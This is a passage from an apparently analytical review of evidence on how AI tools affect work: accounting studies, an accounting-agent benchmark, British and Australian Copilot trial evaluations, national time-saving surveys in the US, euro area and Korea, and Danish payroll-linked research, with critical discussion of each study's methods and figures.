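The 55 per cent difference could partly reflect why people adopted the tool. An accounting firm that buys AI software early may already be better organised than its competitors, and may have clients with simple finances and tidy digital receipts, which are easier for both AI and people to process. An accountant with many small clients also has more reason to try AI than one with a few complicated ones. Choi and Xie acknowledge in their public registration of the study, *Human + AI in Accounting* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024), that the accounting firms in their data selected themselves.

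Researchers can partly answer this from the records because companies started using the software at different times. They can compare changes over the same months at companies that were already using it and companies that were not, as with the staggered rollout that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. Because they compare changes, a company that has always been well organised does not distort the result.

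This method cannot separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changes in the same month. If a company hired a new finance manager who both bought the software and insisted on prompt receipts, the software's estimated effect would include both improvements. That estimate is nearly as large as the entire average delay beyond two weeks, which is a reason to suspect that other changes contributed.

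In the first version of their registration, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, Choi and Xie (2024) planned to answer the main questions with a randomised controlled trial, which they hoped would avoid the problem. By April 2025 they were relying on the partner company's records instead and had added a smaller experiment.

### The pilot experiment and AI errors

For the experiment, Choi and Xie planned to give accountants a set of tasks, such as categorising transactions, and randomly choose who could use AI. The registration lists 50 accountants with AI and 50 without. In the pilot, those with AI finished sooner and categorised more transactions correctly. Random assignment removes the problem of accountants choosing for themselves whether to use AI. The pilot also had a correct answer for each transaction, which the company records lack.

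It supports the claim that AI helps with categorising, but not the much larger differences in clients and closing times, which depend on what happens over weeks of ordinary work. Choi and Xie describe the results as preliminary.

Higher average accuracy can also hide a new kind of error. MIT Sloan reports that when the software offered differing categories for an uncertain transaction, accountants still tended to follow its suggestions. Someone working without AI might have looked for the receipt or asked the client, but accepting a plausible category already on the screen takes less effort. Confidence scores are meant to prevent this by showing people which entries to check, but they only work if people act on them.

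### How experienced accountants use the scores

When the software gave an entry a low confidence score, experienced accountants stepped in more often than junior colleagues and corrected it using what they knew about the business. Less experienced accountants sometimes accepted entries that the software had marked as doubtful, and sometimes ignored suggestions that would have helped. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that junior staff gained less from the software as a result.

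Accountants with one standard deviation more experience also used AI 6 per cent more for categorising transactions and 3 per cent less for accruals, which need more judgement. For example, an accountant who records December's electricity before the bill arrives has to estimate the amount, and may know to lower the estimate because the office was closed for two weeks.

In customer support, by contrast, Brynjolfsson et al. and Ni et al. found that the least skilled workers gained most. The difference may lie in how workers find out about mistakes. A customer who gets a bad answer usually complains within minutes, but a repair misrecorded as equipment can stay in the ledger until an audit. Accountants have to recognise such mistakes themselves, which takes expertise. However, the comparison between experienced and junior accountants is not randomised, and senior staff may handle different clients.

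If this pattern holds, automating data entry could later make the software's errors harder to catch. Experienced accountants catch them by knowing how a business works, which junior accountants have traditionally learned partly by entering its transactions. MIT Sloan's list of open questions includes how firms should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI, which a study of a few months cannot answer.

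### From single entries to whole tasks

The software in Choi and Xie's study dates from 2024 and early 2025. Newer AI agents can attempt a whole piece of accounting work, such as reconciling two sets of records and correcting the differences. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 160 such tasks in ten invented companies. Accountants wrote the tasks and about fourteen marking criteria for each. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 per cent of the criteria overall and 58.6 per cent on data entry tasks.

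Each model tried every task eight times. The highest share of tasks that any model got completely right was 21.5 per cent for at least one attempt and 2.6 per cent for all eight. Models have improved since that test in July 2026, but the gap between the two figures matters to anyone supervising an agent, because an agent that completes a task once may fail at it the next time. An accountant therefore cannot safely skip the check just because the last result was good.

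Checking an agent's work also takes more effort than reviewing a queue of doubtful transactions. An accountant can settle one uncertain payment by looking at its receipt, but the tasks in this test needed an average of seven or eight files each. Reasoning mistakes accounted for most of the failures that Benchek and colleagues examined in the three best models. To find such a mistake, the accountant may have to redo much of the work, which would use up a large part of the time the agent saved.

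## Government departments' evaluations of office AI assistants

Between September 2024 and March 2025, thousands of British civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Dillon and colleagues tested in their randomised trial. Three public bodies evaluated it, relying mainly on what staff reported. Users in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared users with colleagues who had no licence and put the saving at 19 minutes a day. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, used diaries in which staff recorded what they used Copilot for. The diaries showed that staff saved time on written work but lost time on some other tasks, and the evaluation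 found no robust evidence that the savings raised productivity.

| | Government Digital Service | Work and Pensions | Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 3,549 | 1,000 |
| Who got them | Staff at 12 public bodies | Volunteers and nominees | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random |
| Who answered | 7,115 users (36%) | 1,716 users (48%) and 2,535 non-users (27%) | 300 users (32%) |
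| Measure of time | Users' estimates of minutes saved a day | Reported time on eight tasks | One-week diary of tasks |
| Comparison group | None | Staff without licences | None for the diaries |

None of the three evaluations surveyed staff before they got Copilot, so there is no baseline for measuring how users' work changed. The results are not fully independent either, because both departments also took part in the Government Digital Service's trial.

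### Users' estimates in the cross-government trial

Near the end of the three-month trial, the Government Digital Service asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose from ranges that went from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes. The average was 26 minutes a day, which they equated to 13 working days a year. About 17 per cent of users noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving over half an hour a day.

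These figures depend on users' own estimates and on who replied. Only 2 per cent of respondents had never used Copilot, but Microsoft's records show that about 20 per cent of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The two measures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that keen users were more likely to reply. If everyone who didn't reply had saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 licences would be about 9 minutes. The true figure could be higher, since some non-respondents certainly used the tool. The UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), a ministerial statement on the trial, calls the methodology "robust". The survey is good evidence that users liked Copilot and thought it saved them time, but it can't show how much time it saved.

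### Users and non-users at Work and Pensions

Of the three evaluations, only the one by the Department for Work and Pensions had a large comparison group. The department's trial covered head-office staff but not Jobcentre staff. Managers and colleagues nominated some participants, others volunteered, and the department gave out licences on a first-come, first-served basis. In February 2025, it surveyed everyone with a licence. In March, it surveyed a random sample of staff without one, chosen to have a similar mix of grades and business areas.

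People who have never had Copilot can't say how much time it saves them, so the evaluators compared how long each group reported spending each day on eight routine tasks, including writing emails, scheduling meetings and searching for information. They used regression, a statistical method, to compare people who were alike on chosen characteristics.

With no adjustments, the estimated saving was 10 minutes. Adjusting for business area, grade, gender, age, type of job and health raised it to 11 or 12 minutes. When the evaluators also adjusted for interest in AI, it rose to 19. They explain that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks to begin with, for example because they enjoy refining their emails, so comparing them with less keen colleagues understates the saving.

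That may be right, but an estimate that changes so much when the evaluators account for one characteristic might change again if they could account for another, such as motivation. The two groups also differed far more in their initial interest in Copilot than in grade or business area, which makes like-for-like comparisons harder. The department asked users about their earlier interest only after they had used the tool for months, so someone who had come to rely on Copilot might remember being keener at the start than they were.

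#### What the 19 minutes measures

In Markson (2026), *Copilot trial*, a news report on the evaluation, the figure appears as 19 minutes saved per day on average. But it is an average over the eight tasks, not their total. The estimates for the individual tasks were:

| Task | Estimated saving a day |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 26 minutes |
| Writing emails | 25 minutes |
| Summarising information | 24 minutes |
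| Producing or editing documents | 20 minutes |
| Scheduling meetings | 19 minutes |
| Checking own writing | 17 minutes |
| Data analysis or coding | 15 minutes |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 9 minutes |

Together these come to 155 minutes, or about a third of a working day. Users' direct estimates were much lower. Thirty per cent said Copilot saved them more than an hour a day, 33 per cent said 30 to 60 minutes, and 27 per cent said less than 30. Taking the middle of each range, as the Government Digital Service does, gives an average of about 37 minutes. So neither the 19 minutes nor the 155-minute total is a reliable figure for the whole day.

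Users reported spending less time than non-users on every task, including scheduling, which took longer with Copilot at Business and Trade. Some of the difference may therefore come from who got licences or how they answered surveys. The smallest saving was on meeting notes, although these were among the most common uses. Perhaps many people without Copilot wrote no notes, which would leave little time to save.

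### Unused and unneeded work at Business and Trade

The Department for Business and Trade asked its Copilot licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November 2024. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also said whether they had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task without a licence. The evaluators counted all the time spent on a task as a loss if the licence holder hadn't used the output or had done the task only because they had Copilot.

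If an official spends 20 minutes summarising a long document with Copilot and thinks it would have taken 30 minutes by hand, the evaluators record a saving of 10 minutes. They record a loss of 20 minutes if she decides the summary is too poor to use, or if it is fine but she would not have written one without Copilot.

In both cases, the rule correctly measures the time she lost, which is 20 minutes. If the summary was poor and she still needed one, she would have to write it by hand, so the job would take 50 minutes instead of 30. If she would never have written a summary without the tool, the 20 minutes she spent on it were all extra. However, the rule exaggerates the loss if she abandons Copilot's draft, rewrites the summary by hand and enters all 50 minutes in her diary, because the evaluators then subtract 50 minutes instead of 20. It also ignores the value of extra work. Notes from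 a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up count as a loss even if they are useful to a colleague who missed it.

The table shows the average saving per task, in hours, before and after the evaluators applied the rule.

| Task | Diary entries | Before the rule | Unused output as a loss | Unneeded work also as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report or briefing | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
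| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 233 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Summarising emails | 152 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Making slides | 78 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

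Applying the rule left most of the saving from drafting, because officials mostly used the drafts and would have had to write the documents anyway, but removed most of the saving from editing, because people often edited text they would otherwise have left alone. Image generation went from a large saving to a loss because staff discarded many images and would not have made others without Copilot. Scheduling saved nothing even before the rule was applied, though that result rests on only 14 entries.

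Multiplying each task's final figure by its number of entries gives a net saving of about two hours a week, or 24 minutes a day, for each person who kept a diary. Without the rule that subtracts unused or unneeded work, the same calculation gives almost an hour a day, so the rule removes more than half of the reported saving. The 24 minutes is close to the Government Digital Service's 26 minutes, but this is probably a coincidence, because that survey did not ask users to subtract such work. The department warns that its findings are not comparable with those of other departments.

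For every type of task, the time savings recorded in the diaries clustered around zero, but in a minority of entries people reported large savings. Mistaken entries can easily distort the average of such data. The evaluators removed some implausible entries, including ones where people seemed to have typed minutes into a box meant for hours.

Diary keepers may not have been typical either. About 30 per cent of licences went to randomly chosen staff, but those staff returned only 18 per cent of the diaries (about 54). The department could have run a small randomised trial alongside the pilot by also surveying similar staff who were not chosen in the draw.

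### Timing a few tasks

The evaluators also watched 11 people do short invented tasks on a shared screen, and timed them from the recordings. Six worked on a spreadsheet and then a slide, three of them with Copilot. The other five summarised two reports and wrote an email about them, again three with Copilot. A researcher who did not know who had used Copilot marked the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
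|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making a slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The results for summaries and emails fit the diaries, which showed large time savings on summarising research and small ones on emails. But people using Copilot took longer to analyse data and made more mistakes, although diary keepers had reported saving time on this task. Copilot users made slides faster, but the slides were much less accurate, so someone would have had to spend time correcting them. Measuring only the time taken to make the slides would have shown a saving of nearly eight minutes, which is the danger Lijo warns about.

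With two or three people in each group, one slow reader or one Excel expert could have produced any of these differences. The two people who summarised reports without Copilot averaged over 40 minutes and scored poorly for accuracy, so they may just have found the task hard. The evaluators advise treating these results with caution. They are mainly useful as a check on the diaries, and they give a reason to doubt the reported savings on data analysis in particular.

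### Where the time went

Of the Work and Pensions users who answered a question about their saved time, 89 per cent said they spent it on other work tasks. About 60 per cent said they used some of it to improve the quality of their work, or to organise and plan. People could choose more than one answer, so the figures don't show how users divided the time. In interviews, some users described getting to projects that were important but never urgent. Others said they had taken on more responsibilities, or took breaks they used to miss. At Business and Trade, staff mentioned strategic work, training sessions and a lunchtime walk.

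None of this shows whether the departments got more done. The Government Digital Service acknowledged that it could not identify how people spent the time they saved, although over 70 per cent of its users agreed that Copilot let them spend more time on strategic work. Business and Trade's conclusion about productivity rests on little data, because productivity was not a key aim of its evaluation. The evaluators asked six colleagues without licences, who had not noticed any improvement among those with Copilot, but this is weak evidence that Copilot had no effect.

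The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) adds managers' opinions from an Australian trial, for which staff from more than 50 agencies volunteered. According to the agency's *Evaluation findings*, about 65 per cent of managers thought their team's productivity had risen, but 61 per cent could not confidently tell which work Copilot had helped to produce. The managers may be right about productivity, but they probably formed their impression partly from knowing who had the tool and hearing what staff thought of it.

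The Australian evaluators also surveyed staff before, during and after the trial; 1,556 people answered the first survey and 831 the last. About 40 per cent of participants said they had moved time to work such as mentoring, planning or meeting people outside their team. Up to 7 per cent said Copilot added time to some activities. Time spent checking and correcting its output cancelled out part of the savings.

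### Job satisfaction

Civil servants liked Copilot. In the cross-government trial, users rated their satisfaction with it 7.7 out of 10, and 82 per cent did not want to go back to working without it. At the Department for Business and Trade, 72 per cent of diary keepers were satisfied with it. These ratings measure satisfaction with the tool rather than the job, so the answers to questions about work itself are more relevant.

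The Department for Business and Trade asked whether having a Copilot licence had affected people's overall satisfaction at work. About 46 per cent reported a modest improvement and 14 per cent a large one. Another 18 per cent reported no effect, and 20 per cent didn't answer. The question's wording encouraged people to credit Copilot, and there was no comparison group.

The Work and Pensions survey is stronger because it asked users and non-users the same question about their job satisfaction over the past three months. On a scale from 1 to 7, users scored 0.70 points higher. After all adjustments, including for interest in AI, the difference was 0.56. The department calls this a medium effect, but the common convention it uses applies to differences measured in standard deviations, so the label fits only if the standard deviation of people's answers was about one point.

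Users may have been happier in their jobs before the trial, because managers may have nominated staff who were already doing well and enthusiasts were quicker to volunteer. Users also had a reason to answer favourably, because their licences were due to end weeks after the survey and 77 per cent were extremely interested in keeping them. Some of the 0.56 may also reflect pleasure at getting a new tool, as UCLA's trial of record summaries suggested for doctors.

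Interviews suggest that Copilot could make office work more pleasant in some ways. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions said it reduced the mental effort of following a meeting while taking notes, much as clinicians said of AI scribes. An employee with a hearing disability at the Department for Business and Trade used to concentrate constantly for fear of missing something, and could now relax enough to take a sip of water. The department's neurodivergent staff, such as people with ADHD or dyslexia, were more likely than others to recommend Copilot. In the cross-government trial, lower-grade staff reported bigger gains in fulfilment, motivation and work-life balance than the most senior civil servants.

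When the Business and Trade pilot ended, some users, especially those with disabilities, found it hard to readjust to working without the AI assistant. This resembles the drop in enjoyment that Wu and colleagues found, but the loss may be more practical for disabled employees because the assistant had made ordinary tasks easier.

### Random licences at HMRC and larger roll-outs

HMRC, the British tax authority, dealt with two of these weaknesses in a later trial of Copilot. According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, HMRC allocated 3,000 licences at random across roles and adjusted its estimate for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey. It estimated that users saved 2 to 3 per cent of the working week, which is about an hour a week or 12 minutes a day. This is less than half of the Government Digital Service's figure, although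 it still relies on users' own estimates.

Public bodies have since adopted Microsoft Copilot on a much larger scale. HMRC bought 32,000 licences and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*. Constantin (2026) reports in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* that the rollout followed a trial with 30,000 staff, which reported a saving of 43 minutes a day per person. By the Government Digital Service's conversion, that is about 21 working days a year, while HMRC's 12 minutes a day is about six.

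## National surveys of time saved and what workers do with it

The British and Australian evaluations covered organisations that had chosen to try Copilot, and most participating staff wanted it. National surveys cover whole workforces, including people who never use AI, and count any AI tool, but they still depend on workers' own estimates of time saved.

AI is estimated to have saved about 2 per cent of all working hours in the United States in 2026 and nearly 4 per cent in the euro area. Researchers in Korea also asked about output and found almost no connection between the time people saved and the extra work they produced.

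### Hours saved in the United States

Since late 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked American workers every quarter how much time generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content) saves them. Each online survey reaches about 5,000 adults. Workers who used generative AI for their job in the previous week report how many hours they worked. The economists then ask them to imagine that they had not had access to it: "How many additional hours of work would you have needed to complete the same ..." Workers choose from ranges that run from less than one hour to more than four. The question's wording appears in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), a post the three economists wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

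*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, published in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database of economic statistics, combines the answers into the share of all working hours saved, counting people who did not use AI as having saved nothing.

| Quarter | Share of all working hours saved |
|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 1.41% |
| January to March 2025 | 1.62% |
| April to June 2025 | 1.81% |
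| July to September 2025 | 1.75% |
| October to December 2025 | 2.00% |
| January to March 2026 | 2.16% |
| April to June 2026 | 2.17% |

Users of generative AI saved an average of 5.4 per cent of their work hours in November 2024, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 per cent of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Dividing the 2.17 per cent of hours saved across all workers by that share gives a rough saving of 5.5 per cent per user, assuming that users and non-users work similar hours. The saving per user has therefore hardly changed, and the total has grown mainly because more people use AI.

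Users did not report bigger savings in 2026 than in November 2024, which is odd because AI improved enormously in between. Later adopters probably had less use for it than early adopters, which would pull the average down. The top answer range, four hours or more a week, may also hide some of the improvement. Someone whose saving grew from five hours to ten would give that answer both times, and a fifth of users had already given it in November 2024.

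AI assisted with 6.3 per cent of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, and workers reported saving about 20 minutes for each hour in which they used it. Managers save more time than most workers. According to FRED data, the time they saved rose from 2.5 per cent of their working hours in late 2024 to 3.5 per cent in early 2026.

The US Census Bureau asked a similar question in March 2026, but also let respondents answer that AI had saved them no time or that they had needed more. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, which the Bureau published that August, reports that 10 per cent of workers who had used AI in the past week had saved no time and 3 per cent had needed more. A quarter had saved less than an hour, 31 per cent one to two hours, 15 per cent three to four, and another 15 per cent more than four. Using the midpoint of each range, and five hours for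 the highest, gives an average of about 1.9 hours a week per user, close to the 2.2 hours Bick, Blandin and Deming found.

The bureau's main figure for use is 55 per cent of workers, compared with FRED's 39.2 per cent, but it includes everyone who has ever used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks, and the bureau's definition of AI extends to voice recognition. Thirty per cent of these people had not used AI in the past week, which leaves about 38.5 per cent of workers who had. The close match with FRED's figure is reassuring, because Bick, Blandin and Deming recruit from a commercial online panel whose members might be unusually keen on computers.

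### Larger savings in the euro area

The European Central Bank surveys about 20,000 people in 11 euro-area countries every month. Its economists António Dias Da Silva, Laura Lebastard and David Sondermann published the survey's latest figures on AI in August 2026. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), the share of workers using AI on the job rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 41 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in 2026. The median user saved three hours a week, or 7.7 per cent of median working time.

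In an extract from their post on the website Human Progress, the economists note that only 48.8 per cent of workers both used AI and saved time with it. They multiply that share by the median saving among those workers, 7.7 per cent, to estimate that AI saved about 3.8 per cent of working hours across the whole economy. A few people reported very large savings, so the mean is probably above the median and the total reported saving above 3.8 per cent. But the very large answers are also the most likely to be exaggerated.

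The economists add that saved hours may not raise output if the employer cannot use the extra capacity. Bick, Blandin and Deming similarly warned in 2025 that people who finish sooner without their employer knowing may spend the saved time resting.

The bank's surveys also cover feelings about job security, which is part of job quality. *AI adoption and employment prospects* (Dias da Silva and Weißler, 2025), an earlier post based on the same survey, reported that some workers feared losing their jobs to AI but most did not. In 2026, workers in most occupations still did not see the time savings as a threat to their jobs, though the share with a positive view of AI fell from 43 to 41 per cent in a year.

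### Which tasks workers hand over

In the Census Bureau's survey, 27 per cent of all workers, or about half of those who had used AI at work, had used it for administrative tasks. More had used it to search for information (37 per cent), to write (32 per cent) or to summarise and translate (31 per cent).

The most common uses of AI save less time than some rarer ones. In the euro area, people who used AI for coding saved almost eight hours a week, but only about 8 per cent of workers used it this way. Data analysis and the automation of routine tasks also saved a relatively large amount of time, while research, writing and editing were among the most common uses and saved much less.

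People who do routine computer work for a living make relatively little use of AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) show workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and ask which they do and which AI helps with. By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their job. In the surveys since August 2025, 61 per cent of people who read documents to gather technical information used AI to do it, as did 55 per cent of those who prepare data for analysis. But only 8 per cent of receptionists and information clerks used it at all, and none of the respondents who recorded service or repair work used it for that task.

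Clerical and administrative workers also used AI less than researchers had predicted from what the technology can do. Bick and colleagues suggest that many of them have modest technical skills or must follow strict rules on confidential data. People in jobs with a lot of autonomy tended to use AI more than predicted. So professionals who do some administration alongside their main work may benefit before clerks who do it all day.

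#### Work that AI has taken over from people

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, surveyed 1,106 employed Americans about ten common tasks in July 2026 for *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). One in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor.

Respondents most often named data analysis as a task in which AI had replaced people (7.1 per cent), followed by reading work documents (5.7 per cent) and maintaining records (5.3 per cent). The gap between data analysis and record-keeping is about 20 people, so it may be due to chance. AI use differs much more between the two tasks. Of people who analyse data, 46 per cent use AI for it, compared with 25 per cent of those who maintain records, the lowest share for any of the ten tasks. AI may still have replaced people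 nearly as often in record-keeping because more workers keep records than analyse data.

AI usually does only part of a task. Among people who design software or computer systems, 10 per cent said AI did most or all of the work. The share was below 7 per cent for every other task. Workers reported saving time on 37 per cent of tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53 per cent of those where it did most or all. This fits the model of Demirer and colleagues, in which workers spend less time checking when they hand over several steps together. But workers chose how much to hand over, and may have handed over more of the work on tasks AI already did well.

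About one task in six took longer with AI, whether AI did part of the work or nearly all of it. Epoch AI suggests that some people may be doing more of the task or doing it better. Respondents may also be spending time on tasks that colleagues used to do, even if the team as a whole spends less time on them.

Respondents used 66 per cent of AI's output with minor edits at most, and had to redo or heavily rework 5 per cent. Epoch AI found no consistent link between the amount of editing and the time saved. Editing is a poor measure of the time spent checking, though, because a careful reader may spend ten minutes on a draft and change nothing.

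### Time saved and output in Korea

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) goes further than the American and European surveys by asking what happened to the saved time. Both economists work at the Bank of Korea, the central bank, which paid for the study. They surveyed 5,512 workers from an online panel in May and June 2025 and weighted the answers to match the Korean workforce.

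Workers first gave their total weekly hours and their actual working hours, excluding breaks and idle time. They then picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation. For each task, they said how AI had changed the time it took and whether the task gave them a sense of fulfilment or achievement. They also estimated their current output on a scale where 100 was their output before AI, so 120 means 20 per cent more.

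The 37.4 per cent of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week cut their working time by 3.8 per cent on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Roughly half of them saved little or nothing, some saved more than 20 per cent, and a few spent longer. On average, a single task accounted for about 70 per cent of a user's saving. Less experienced workers saved more, as in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of customer support.

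| Survey | Hours saved by users | Hours saved across all workers |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, May to June 2025 | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| United States, April to June 2026 | About 5.5% | 2.2% |
| Euro area, 2026 | 7.7% (median) | 3.8% |

The Korean figures are lower partly because they are a year older. In the same months of 2025, the US figure for all workers was 1.8 per cent. The Korean survey also asked about each task separately and let people say that AI made it take longer, which may have produced more cautious answers than asking for one total.

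#### Rest at work

Suh and Oh found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time users saved and the change in their output. People who saved a lot of time were no more likely to report extra output than people who saved none. The result was the same after adjusting for age, education, occupation and industry.

Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as rest at work, but the share of work time that users spent resting or idle rose by only 1.3 percentage points. In a 40-hour week that is about half an hour, or a third of the hour and a half they saved. The remaining hour may have gone into a shorter week or other tasks.

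They explain this with a simple model in which a worker values pay, free time and fulfilling tasks. If instructing and checking AI takes more time than AI saves, a task takes longer than before, as a few users reported. Otherwise the worker has spare time and decides how to use it. Producing more is worth the effort if it leads to higher pay. An employee with a fixed salary and workload gains little from producing more, so the model predicts that they will rest. They may also spend more time on tasks they find fulfilling.

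If the model is right, people whose income depends on their output should produce more with AI. A June 2026 follow-up by the Bank of Korea supports this. Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch* reports that productivity rose among the self-employed, professionals and heavy users of AI. The result for the self-employed is the most persuasive because they keep what they earn. The result for heavy users is less persuasive because they may be the people whose work suits AI best.

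The Bank of Korea also blames employers for not reorganising work around AI. Kim writes in *Bank of Korea report* that only 9.6 per cent of Korean companies had adopted AI by 2024, while 51.8 per cent of workers in the 2025 survey had used it for their jobs. An employee who unofficially uses ChatGPT to finish a report early may have to wait for a colleague to do the next step at the usual speed.

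#### How far to trust the output figures

The correlation does not show that output stayed the same. Suppose AI lets two people work 10 per cent faster. One does the same work in less time, reporting a time saving and an output of 100. The other works the same hours, reporting no time saving and an output of 110. If everyone were like these two, AI would be raising output, but the people who saved the most time would have gained the least output. People whom AI helps a great deal might report both a time saving and more output, and the two patterns could cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero.

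Suh and Oh make this more likely by measuring changes in the weekly hours spent on each task. A bookkeeper who uses the saved time to process more invoices spends as long on invoices as before, so her saving may not appear. Bick, Blandin and Deming avoid this problem by asking how long "the same amount of work" would have taken.

Self-reported output is also a rough measure, and random errors in people's answers make any real correlation look weaker. 36.1 per cent of users said their output had fallen since they began using AI, and 40.4 per cent of that group said they were not yet used to it. It seems unlikely that more than a third of users would keep using a tool that makes them produce less, so some of them may have misunderstood the question.

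The Korean survey is therefore reasonable evidence that workers spend some of the saved time resting, which most other studies cannot detect, but weak evidence that AI left output unchanged. Company records would be a better test of output, and Danish researchers have linked similar surveys to payroll records to check hours and earnings. All of these surveys also depend on how accurately people estimate the time they save.

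#### Fulfilling tasks and satisfaction

The share of working time that people spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. Whether it rises depends on which tasks AI speeds up. Suppose someone spends 20 hours a week on tasks she finds fulfilling and 20 on tasks she doesn't. If AI saves her two hours of unfulfilling work and she rests or goes home early, fulfilling tasks make up 53 per cent of her remaining working time. If it saves two hours of fulfilling work instead, they make up 47 per cent.

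In Korea, AI saved the most time on problem-solving and data analysis (11.8 per cent) and on developing educational materials (9.8 per cent), tasks that many people probably enjoy more than routine work such as filing. It added time to a few tasks, including handling customer complaints. AI therefore does not reliably remove tedious work and leave the interesting work, and Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that losing the interesting work can make the rest feel duller.

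Users who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs, even compared with people whose output had changed by the same amount. On a scale from −5 (much less satisfied) to 5 (much more satisfied), each 1 per cent of time saved went with a rise of 0.039 points, so the average user's saving of 3.8 per cent corresponds to a very small rise of about 0.15 points. Producing 10 per cent more went with a rise of 0.07 points. People who like AI may overestimate both the time it saves and how much it has improved their jobs, which could account for part of the link between time saved and satisfaction. Suh and Oh also found that relatively few workers were clearly better off in both their time and their mix of tasks.

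### What workers want AI to take over

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked American workers which of their tasks they would like an AI agent to do. They analyzed responses from 1,500 people in 104 occupations, covering 844 tasks that can be done on a computer. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, recruited participants through LinkedIn and online work platforms between January and May 2025. After a spoken interview about their work, participants rated how much they would want AI to do each task completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job.

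For 46.1 per cent of the tasks, the average rating of automation was above 3, the midpoint of the scale. People in favour most often said that automation would free up time for high-value work (69.4 per cent of answers), while 46.6 per cent said the task was repetitive and a quarter said it was stressful. Korean users, by contrast, reported spending some of their saved time on rest. The two results are compatible, because people may hope to do more important work but have no chance or incentive to start it when they finish early.

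People were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed or that seemed important to keeping their jobs, although both links were fairly weak. In the arts, design and media, only 17.1 per cent of tasks had an average rating above 3. One participant from that sector wanted AI to make work "less repetitive and tedious" but not to create content. Across all occupations, 28 per cent of participants expressed worries or negative feelings about using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45 per cent did not trust it to be accurate or reliable, and 23 per cent feared it would replace them.

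Most workers did not want to hand over their whole jobs to AI. When asked how much people and AI would need to work together on each task, workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often chose an equal partnership. Workers also tended to want more involvement than AI experts considered necessary. An employer that automates as much as possible could therefore save time but take away tasks its staff would rather keep, leaving them with somewhat less autonomy.

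People disagreed a lot about the same tasks. After adjusting for characteristics such as age, income and attitudes to AI, the task being rated explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in ratings. Each task had about eight ratings on average, so whether its mean rating fell just above or just below 3 was partly luck. Two accountants may feel quite differently about handing over the same reconciliation, and their employer is likely to learn more by asking them than by consulting a national list of tasks that people want to automate.

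Shao and colleagues also compared workers' wishes for automation with records of how people used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, around the start of 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of its use. Some of these occupations may be so small that they would account for little use anyway. But clerical workers also used AI little in Bick and colleagues' survey, which suggests that the people with the most tedious computer work often don't delegate it.

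## Danish surveys linked to payroll records

National surveys measure how much time workers think AI saves them, but not whether their pay or hours change as a result. To find out, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked survey answers from about 25,000 workers in Denmark to monthly payroll records in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, first circulated in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

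Two years after ChatGPT's release, Danish surveys linked to payroll records showed no detectable change in the earnings or recorded hours of people who used AI chatbots, and ruled out average effects larger than 2 per cent. But some users had taken on new tasks, and users were more likely than other workers to have changed occupation.

### Joining survey answers to payroll records

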